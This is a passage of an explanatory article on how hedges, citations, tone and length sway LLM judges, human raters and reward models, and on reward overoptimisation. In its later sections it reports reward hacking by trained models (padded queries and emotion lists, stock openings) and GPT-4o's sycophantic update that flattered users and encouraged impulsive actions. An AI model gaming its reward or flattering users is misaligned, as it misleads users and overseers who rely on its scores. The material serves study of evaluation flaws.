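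The instruction-following items have no reference answer. The judge compares a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, such as converting five seconds to milliseconds, and has to pick the correct one. Lee and colleagues tried every combination of plain, hedged and boosted responses, and ran each pair in both orders. When only the correct response had a hedge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, Llama-3-70B's from 88.5% to 72.0%, and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing. All five judges also became less accurate when the correct response had a booster and the incorrect one was plain. They seem to have preferred answers with no hedges or boosters, and to have penalised hedges more than boosters.

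A hedge matters more when two answers are close in quality. In a further test, Llama-3-70B compared responses from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither could be correct. It chose the stronger model's response 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to only the stronger model's responses, that figure fell to 22.8%. A developer who relied on that comparison would have picked the weaker model because the stronger model's responses contained hedges.

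### Newer judges

All five EMBER judges date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer ones. Two studies from 2026 test the same tendency with different items.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used a language model to rewrite pairs of responses that people had ranked, making the better response sound less assertive and the worse one more assertive. They then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% for o4-mini and 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The highest share was 68.4%, for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge. Across seven reward models, the share ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%.

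These rates may be too low. To make sure the rewriting had not changed which response was better, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human ranking. That check would also have removed any pair in which the assertive wording misled Gemini, and such pairs are probably the most likely to mislead other judges.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Judges chose between a wrong answer with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and a right one with phrases such as "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. There are no results for the same answers in plain wording, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with tone. Tone therefore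 misled the judges in at most 1% to 8% of cases, depending on the judge.

This is a large improvement on Llama-3-8B, but the test may be easy for a strong model. TruthfulQA has been public for years, and a judge that can already answer the questions does not have to rely on tone. The result is weaker evidence about questions the judge could not answer itself, where a hedge is most likely to be justified.

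### How people treat hedged answers

Unlike the judges, the human annotators in the EMBER study did not penalise hedges. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the question-answering items to nine annotators in three groups, each of which saw a different version of the answers. The annotators' accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% with boosters and 87.0% with hedges, a difference of one verdict in 300. However, those who saw hedged answers agreed with one another slightly less often than those in the other groups.

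An earlier study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found that tone had a clear effect. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive each text was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

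The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. An evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that caution made the models less accurate.

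Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality, at 0.68. This is weaker evidence of bias, because better texts may sound more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues say the direction of the effect is hard to determine. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault in their first experiment, so they may account for part of the correlation.

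The two studies most likely differ because only EMBER's annotators had a reference answer. They saw the correct answer next to the one they were marking and were told to check whether the two matched. If the reference is "Neil Young" and the answer names Neil Young, its tone is irrelevant. Hosking's crowdworkers had no list of correct facts, so they had to judge for themselves whether a product description or a guide was accurate. This takes effort, and in the first experiment they agreed with one another less about factual errors than about any other kind of error. A reader who cannot easily check a claim may take the writer's confidence as a sign that the claim is accurate.

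Neither study tested this by giving a reference to only some annotators. The studies also differed in what they changed. EMBER added a single phrase to a short answer, while Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of a whole text and, with it, some of the content. Results for LLM judges are mixed. Llama-3-70B fits the explanation, since it lost only 3 points to hedges when it had a reference and 16.5 when it had to choose between two responses without one. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, losing 19 points with a reference and 5 without.

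If the explanation is right, it matters for reward models, because the people who label preference data often have no reference answer. Hosking and colleagues found a possible sign of this in Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data. It sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from only one model.

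### The case for penalising hedges

Some hedges deserve a penalty. Suppose a user asks how many days are in a leap year, and the model replies that there are generally thought to be 366, although the user may wish to confirm this. The caveat takes time to read and suggests a doubt that does not exist. A model that hedges every answer does more damage, because its users can no longer tell which answers need checking. Its answers can also never be clearly wrong. A scorer that ignored hedges would rate this model as highly as one that answered "366".

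Evidence also suggests that hedges are an unreliable guide to a model's confidence. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, instructing them to hedge when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they generated 20 more answers to the same question and measured how far those answers agreed with the sentence. They then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a given hedge. If a model used "probably" consistently, the word's average on one set of questions would predict the model's confidence when it used the word on another.

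The averages predicted confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On different sets, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. The hedges also had similar averages within each set, so a user could learn little from whether a model wrote "perhaps" or "likely".

Part of the trouble is putting a probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of a simulated forecast, such as a flood prediction, and asked them to describe it by choosing one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The models usually chose the same phrases when they saw the same forecast again, but their phrases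 often did not follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving them the key statistics did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but they included GPT-5.4.

One of Liu and Cohan's results counts against defending the penalty on the grounds that users could not have relied on hedges anyway and so lose little when a model stops hedging. Most of their models ranked the hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but the ranking included sentences with no hedge at all. When the researchers left those out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether these models hedged therefore gave much more consistent information than which hedge they chose, and a penalty that leads a model to stop hedging removes that more useful information.

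### Why a fixed penalty fails

Whether a hedge is worth including depends on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose that a wrong claim does a reader 10 units more harm when the model states it flatly than when it adds a hedge. Suppose also that every hedge costs the reader 1 unit in time and distraction. If the claim has a probability p of being right, the average value of the hedge is

value = 10 × (1 − p) − 1

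Hedging a claim that is 55% likely to be right is worth 3.5 units. Hedging one that is 99% likely to be right is worth −0.9 units, so the model should leave the hedge out. The break-even point is 90%. Different penalties would move that point, but the value of a hedge would still depend on how likely the claim is to be right.

The constructed scorer takes off 2 points in both cases because p is not part of its rule. As with length, changing the weight does not help, because it affects useful and needless hedges alike. Penalising strong hedges more than weak ones does not help either, since "I'm not sure" may be right for one claim and absurd for another. Rules that aren't about hedging can also discourage useful hedges, such as a length penalty, or right-or-wrong grading that gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong guess.

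A scorer that uses a reference answer to penalise hedges only on correct claims would still penalise justified hedges. If a model makes 100 claims that are each 55% likely to be right and puts "probably" in front of all of them, about 55 will be correct. The scorer would penalise the hedges on those claims, although the model had the same reason to hedge the rest. An evaluator cannot tell from a single answer whether "probably" was the right word, and has to check how often the model was right across many answers in which it expressed the same confidence.

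## Points for trust keywords, citations and tone

Scorers can also give points for wording that sounds trustworthy or friendly, which is how the false answer about Chaucer got seven of its 15 points.

### Trust keywords

A keyword rule adds points each time an answer contains a phrase such as "according to" or "studies show". It can also count disclaimers and citations. Rewarding sources is reasonable because readers can check a claim that comes with one, but a matching phrase does not show that the source exists, supports the claim, or is right.

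Phrase matching also makes mistakes like those of hedge counting. It would give points to "No studies show that this works" for containing "studies show", and to "according to my horoscope" for containing "according to". "A trial with 4,000 nurses found no benefit" is much more informative about the evidence, but it would get no points unless "trial" or "found" were on the list.

A disclaimer such as "this is not medical advice" is even weaker evidence of quality, since a developer can add it to every answer, right or wrong. If a company needs the disclaimer for legal reasons, a separate pass-or-fail check is better than points, because points for the disclaimer could offset a mistake in the advice.

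A full citation is more useful than a trust keyword because the reader can look up its source. A program that only counts citations doesn't check the source. Adding "(Harris, 2011)" to the false claim that Chaucer was born in Canterbury in 1400 would raise the count by one, whether or not that source exists. To find out whether a citation supports a claim, a person or a program has to open the source and compare it with the claim, which goes beyond scoring surface features.

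### How people judge citations

Members of the public seem to like citations, including irrelevant ones. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Each user asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and could vote for the better one. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with extra terms for differences between the answers, such as length and number of citations.

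The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. With everything else in the model equal, an answer that is one unit ahead on the researchers' normalised scale has a 1 / (1 + e^−0.209) chance of winning, or about 55%. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which gives about 58% for the same lead.

The researchers also checked whether the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into separate claims and labelled the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The coefficients for supporting citations (0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273) were almost the same. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

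These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, and others to pages that differed only subtly from the claim, so a user would have had to open the page and read it closely to notice. But a reward model trained on such votes would get little training signal for distinguishing citations that support a claim from those that do not.

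Points for reputable sources would not have matched the votes either. After adjusting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that answers citing Wikipedia did slightly worse and answers citing social media slightly better. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or unsuitable when the user wants current information. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports no strong preference for news sources with better quality ratings. It also reports that the number of citations was no longer a significant predictor when both answers cited at least one news source. Having some citations may matter more than having many, but an effect is also harder to detect in this smaller set of conversations.

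*SciArena* (2025) describes a similar site where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. The number of citations influenced votes much less there than in Search Arena, and voters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, adjusting for answer length and differences in content. When the gap in citation counts grew by one standard deviation, the answer with more citations became 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The same increase in the variety of sources made an answer 1.8 points more likely to win. The researchers judging the answers therefore tended to prefer one that drew evenly on several sources to one that cited the same few repeatedly.

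A second set of 169 comparisons, by annotators with PhD-level training, showed the same two tendencies. These annotators also penalised mismatches, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh entry in the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 points. Both groups could check the cited sources, but so could Search Arena users, by following the links. The difference may be that researchers know the literature or are more used to checking.

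### How LLM judges treat citations

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four LLM judges, which saw the answers but could not open the sources. On the SciArena pairs, all four favoured a variety of sources more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically to judge, penalised extra citations heavily (12.8 points), Llama 3.3-70B penalised them slightly (2.1 points), and the other two showed no clear preference for more or fewer. On the smaller set, none of the judges penalised mismatched citations as strongly as the human annotators did.

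In another test, the researchers altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text unchanged. Future publication years, wrong past years and scrambled titles each made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose the altered answer. The size of the drop was a poor guide to how serious the fault was. Swapping the web addresses between references lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. Yet swapped addresses would probably harm a reader more than a wrong year, because the links would lead to the wrong sources. The judges also penalised wrong past years more than future ones, although a future year is obviously wrong and a past one usually has to be looked up.

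Adding references to an answer can also lower its score. Earlier research had found that LLM judges treat even irrelevant references as a sign of quality, and Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested whether a developer could exploit this. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. In one version, they added genuine references on the general topic to the end of each answer. In the other, they spread five to seven references through the text, chosen to suit GPT-4's answer to the same question. The model's score fell by 49% in the first version and 48% in the second. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often described the citations as "unnecessary".

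This result comes from one judge and one answering model, so it does not show that the trick fails with judges in general. In Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge also has to consider whether answers are concise, and most of the topics are technical, so a reader may not expect a list of references. Feuer and colleagues think a more careful attempt might succeed.

The result is compatible with Search Arena, where the chatbots had searched the web to write their answers. Feuer and colleagues instead attached references to answers that had not used them. Different judges in different settings rewarded citations, ignored them or marked them down, so a fixed bonus of three points per citation would often fail even to predict what a judge will prefer.

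### Rules for tone

Tone is harder to define than a citation, but a program can count some of its signs. Comet's *Heuristic metrics* documents three such rules in Opik:

- **Tone** flags text that sounds aggressive or negative. It uses lists of positive and negative words, a limit on exclamation marks, a limit on the share of capital letters, and a list of forbidden phrases. An evaluator can change the limits, replace the lists, or switch off a list by supplying an empty one.
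- **Sentiment** uses VADER, a program with a dictionary of words rated as positive or negative. It combines the ratings into a score from −1 to 1. Scores of 0.05 or more count as positive, and scores of −0.05 or less as negative.
- **Readability** uses the Flesch formulas, which estimate how easy a text is to read from the length of its words and sentences.

Comet's example for the Tone metric is "THIS IS TERRIBLE!!!", which has a negative word, all capital letters and three exclamation marks. Few people would want a customer service bot to write that. The rules do worse when the news itself is bad, such as when a user asks what happened to the Titanic and a simple word-list scorer adds a point for each positive word and subtracts one for each negative word.

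| Answer | Words counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic sank on its first voyage, and about 1,500 people died in the disaster. | died, disaster | −2 |
| Happily, the Titanic arrived safely in New York, and everyone aboard had a wonderful time. | happily, safely, wonderful | +3 |

The first answer is true and the second is false, but VADER would also label the first negative and the second positive, because it rates words rather than claims. An evaluator who averaged such scores would penalise a model for accurate answers about shipwrecks, diseases and failed companies. Removing "died" from the list would fix this example, but the scorer would then miss the word in a threat.

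Readability has the same limitation. The Flesch reading-ease score is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

and a higher score means easier text. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" scores 14 points higher than "Canberra is the capital of Australia", because "Sydney" has one syllable fewer and the sentence has only six words. The easier sentence is the false one.

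These checks are useful when the evaluator cares about the wording itself. A company can scan every reply from its support bot for insults, shouting or a phrase its lawyers have forbidden. A publisher of children's books can set Opik's Readability metric to give full scores only to text within a chosen range of school grades. A sudden fall in average sentiment after a software update may also be worth investigating. False alarms will still happen, for instance when an answer contains many acronyms or computer code in capital letters, so it is safer to review an answer that fails a check than to deduct from its quality score.

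### How judges and voters respond to tone

Tone can affect an LLM judge's scores more than mistakes do. Feuer and colleagues altered a model's answers in several ways and measured how much each change lowered the score GPT-4o-mini gave the model.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording with few synonyms | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
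| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

The gap between 13% and 96% overstates the problem somewhat. The researchers asked for the rudest tone they could get without toxic content, and under the judge's instructions, answers should normally be friendly. The factual change affected only one point in each answer, and some answers were long. But the judge was also supposed to assess correctness, and polite but wrong advice usually leaves a user worse off than rude but correct advice.

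Human voters tend to favour cheerful answers. Arena's *Sentiment Control* analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, the general-purpose site that also hosted Search Arena. A language model sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from "very negative" to "very positive", regardless of whether the subject was pleasant. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative.

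Even very negative answers beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena suggests this is probably because some users asked the chatbots to insult them for fun and preferred the one that did. A rule that always deducted points for negativity would get those cases wrong too.

When Arena adjusted its rankings for tone and emojis as well as formatting and length, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena notes that cheerful answers may also be better, so the win rates do not show how many votes were due to tone alone.

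Reward models may disagree about tone. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for examining reward models and tries it on two of them. When they scored pairs of answers that differed in how confident they sounded, Skywork-Reward penalised the confident wording (an effect of −2.08 standard deviations) and ArmoRM rewarded it (+2.40). These apparently large effects come from only two pairs. Nadaf's tests of other features used one to three pairs each, and he warns that such small samples give unstable results.

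Another test in the same paper suggests the opposite for Skywork-Reward. When Nadaf shifted the model's internal representation of an answer in a direction associated with confidence, the reward rose. But it rose almost as much when he shifted the representation towards hedging. Together, the two tests don't reliably show whether Skywork-Reward rewards confident wording.

Training can also make a model use a particular tone habitually. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that their smallest Qwen model began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately" and a phrase such as "I must inform you".

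### Models trained to be warm

Points for friendliness matter more if making a model friendlier also makes it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained the five models on the rewritten responses and compared them with the original models on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

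The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four sets.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it. A friendliness scorer that compared each original with its warm version would have given the less accurate model the higher score in all five pairs.

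Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. To test whether any extra training would raise error rates, they also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, with no training, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

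The result may depend on how the researchers defined warmth. In their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the rewriting instructions told GPT-4o to offer reassurance and encouragement and to validate the user's feelings. A model trained on such examples could also learn to validate the user's opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on responses that disagree kindly, which might avoid this, but they did not test it.

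The damage was also easy to overlook. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models scored about the same as the originals, and only Llama-8b scored lower, on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests and a friendliness score would have concluded that the other four had improved.

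## What happens when the score is optimised

The warm models learned by imitating friendly answers that the researchers had prepared. When a developer optimises a score instead, nobody chooses the answers to imitate in advance, and any habit that raises the score can become more common in the model's answers.

Developers can optimise a score by choosing the highest-scoring of several answers (best-of-n), training a model on the score, or adjusting a product until it does well on a public leaderboard. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so it can only pick from answers the model already writes. Training changes what the model writes, so it can produce answers unlike any that the scorer's designers looked at. When tuning for a leaderboard, a developer can also study what the voters or judges like and aim for it.

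### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

A small calculation shows how selection can make answers worse. Suppose that a model's answers vary in quality, Q, and in length, L. Both are in standard deviations from the average, both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and neither predicts the other. Readers want quality and find extra length tiresome, so the value of an answer to them is

V = Q − 0.5L

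The scorer measures quality perfectly but also gives length a weight of b:

S = Q + bL

The developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest S. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which we can call m, averages 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. Since S has a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), the winning score averages m√(1 + b²). Each extra point of S comes with an average of (1 − 0.5b) / (1 + b²) points of V, which is the covariance of S and V divided by the variance of S. Multiplying the two gives

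expected V of the chosen answer = m × (1 − 0.5b) / √(1 + b²)

An answer picked at random has an expected value of 0.

| Scorer's weight on length (b) | Winning score, n = 16 | Winning score, n = 100 | Value to reader, n = 16 | Value to reader, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.97 | 2.80 | 1.97 | 2.80 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.55 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 5.61 | 0 | 0 |
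| 3 | 5.58 | 7.93 | −0.28 | −0.40 |

A weight of −0.5 matches the readers' own, and no scorer can do better. With b = 1, selection still helps but delivers less than a third of the possible gain. With b = 2, selection gives no gain, however many answers the developer generates. Above b = 2, more selection makes the answers worse. With b = 3, going from 16 answers to 100 lowers the value from −0.28 to −0.40, but a developer who watched only the score would think the answers had improved, because the winning score rises from 5.58 to 7.93.

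The answers that win with b = 3 are still better than average in quality, by 0.56 when n = 16, so a spot check of quality alone would show an improvement. But they are also 1.68 longer than average, which reduces their value to the reader by 0.84.

Random errors in a scorer do less harm. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality always rises with the score, but more slowly than the score suggests, because some answers score well by chance. Selection makes answers worse only if the score rewards something readers dislike or stops tracking quality among extreme answers.

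In the calculation above, value moves in only one direction as n grows, because every unit of length costs the reader the same. Suppose instead that readers tolerate an answer slightly off the ideal length but not one far off, so that V = Q − 0.2L². With b = 1, an answer with score s then has an expected value of

0.5s − 0.05s² − 0.1

This rises until s = 5 and falls after that. The highest score averages only 2.50 with 16 answers and 3.55 with 100, so selection would appear to help in a test of either size. The harm would appear only with thousands of answers, or with training that raised the score as high.

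### Past the peak

Gao and colleagues found this rise and fall in their 2022 experiment, in which a large reward model stood in for the truth. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.35 for 16 answers and 1.90 for 100. The true score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely:

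best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) under the best-of-n formula. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more preference labels gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The team also tried a KL penalty, a common safeguard that deducts reward as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping the training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The curve's constants depend on the reward model and its data, so a developer cannot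 work out a safe amount of optimisation from someone else's curve.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences used as a stand-in for true quality. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

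### Training on length alone

How much of the gain from preference training could come from length? Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested this by replacing the learned reward with one that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length got a reward of 1, and the reward fell as the answer became shorter or longer. The targets were longer than the average answer of the original model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama. On each of three datasets, Singhal and colleagues trained the model once with this reward and once with an ordinary learned reward. They also tried generating eight answers and keeping the longest, which required no training. The table shows how often a panel of LLM judges preferred each method's answers to the original model's.

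| Data | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have favoured longer answers, but such a bias cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won. Answers from length-only training were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56% of the time.

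Training on length must therefore have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, which they used in both kinds of training, was responsible. Repetitive filler would have moved the model far from its original style, so the penalty may have led it to add description instead. Without the penalty, the win rate for length-only training was just 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

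Among answers of similar length, the rise in learned reward was only 2% of the overall rise on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The experiments used small models and reward models from 2023, so they are little guide to how much current training depends on length. They do show that a higher win rate after training is poor evidence that a reward model learned anything beyond length.

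### Two rewards that models exploited

According to Wang and colleagues, training readily produces surface features because they are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning. Two papers from 2026 show how this happened with rewards that did not explicitly include length.

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries for a large short-video platform. When someone watches a video and then searches, the model uses the video to guess what they are looking for. There is no correct rewrite to compare against, so the team judged rewrites with the platform's own relevance model, which scores how well a query matches a video. A rewrite earned a high reward if it matched videos users had clicked and did not match videos they had ignored.

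The model learned to add clauses naming several things the user might mean. In an invented example, "jaguar" might become "jaguar car review or jaguar animal hunting". The relevance model gave slightly higher scores for shared words, and the clicked videos covered a wider range of meanings than the ignored ones. Extra clauses therefore raised the match with the clicked videos more than with the ignored ones. Wen and colleagues call this hedging in the gambler's sense of covering several outcomes, rather than expressing doubt.

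A second flaw made the first worse. The system cut every rewrite to 30 tokens before scoring it, to match what the search engine would use, so a model was not penalised for running past the limit.

The reward and related measures kept improving throughout. The team noticed the problem because they also tracked the average length of the rewrites and the share that hit the limit. They added a small penalty that, by their formula, removes about 3% of the reward from a rewrite that hits the limit. They then trained the model twice on the same week of data, with and without the penalty. Without it, 82% of rewrites hit the limit, compared with 38% with it. Relevance to the clicked videos, a measure that excludes the penalty, rose from 0.374 to 0.394 when the penalty was added, so the extra words had not been improving the matches.

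*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions of the person in it. The reward compared the model's list with a reference list, using emotion wheels (charts that group related emotions) to count synonyms as matches. Extra synonyms did not affect the score, and each additional word was another chance to match the reference, so the model produced long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant.

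Lian and colleagues tried three penalties that multiply the reward by a fraction when the model lists more emotions than the reference. If the reference has two emotions and the model lists eight, the strictest penalty leaves 1/7 of the reward, the middle one 1/4 and the mildest 1/3. All three stopped the overlong lists, but the strictest also degraded the reward during training.

The model without a penalty padded its lists but scored highest on the benchmark, at 68.39. The three penalised versions scored between 67.60 and 68.05. The benchmark uses the same kind of matching as the reward, so it has the same flaw and cannot reveal it.

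### Writing penalties during training

Both teams noticed a bad habit and wrote a penalty for it by hand. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, together with their rewards, and looks for habits that the reward model seems to be encouraging. It can add one new penalty each time, written as a short description of the habit. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and the training reward becomes

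reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on replies to people seeking mental health counselling and on short stories, two tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right. They used separate benchmarks to estimate true quality.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
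|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while quality peaked and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The penalties reduced the fall but did not eliminate it, and the best result was higher with them than without.

By the end of training without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and the repetition is visible only across many answers, so a scorer that processes answers one at a time has no basis for marking it down. The team also trained on longer conversations in which the reward model was given the counsellor's earlier replies, but quality still fell eventually.

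To try to fix the reward model, Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the habits they had found, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained it. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% against 78.5%), but the language model trained on it still exploited it, mostly through different habits.

The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so the penalties might have pushed the replies towards what GLM scores highly. But with a different judge, Kimi-K3, the final scores were 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them, a larger gap than with GLM. The method still depends on a language model to recognise bad habits, and it can only penalise a habit that has already appeared.

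### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI gave a detailed account of a similar failure in ChatGPT, which it said 500 million people used each week. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

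In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, 2025, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update as a whole had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the ratings were probably not the only cause of the sycophancy.

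The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward, because they also relied partly on what users liked. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal that the model was pleasing users too much, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

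### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

On April 5, 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. The announcement attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

Three days later, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to also rank the downloadable version, and changed their policies. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site did not specifically forbid customised entries, and Meta had labelled the model as experimental.

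According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons in the published contests, which suggests that the customisation affected style. The downloadable Maverick later entered the ranking in 32nd place. The gap between the two models' rankings cannot be attributed to style alone, because Meta has not published everything that differed between them. But it shows that the advertised rating was a poor guide to the model people could use.

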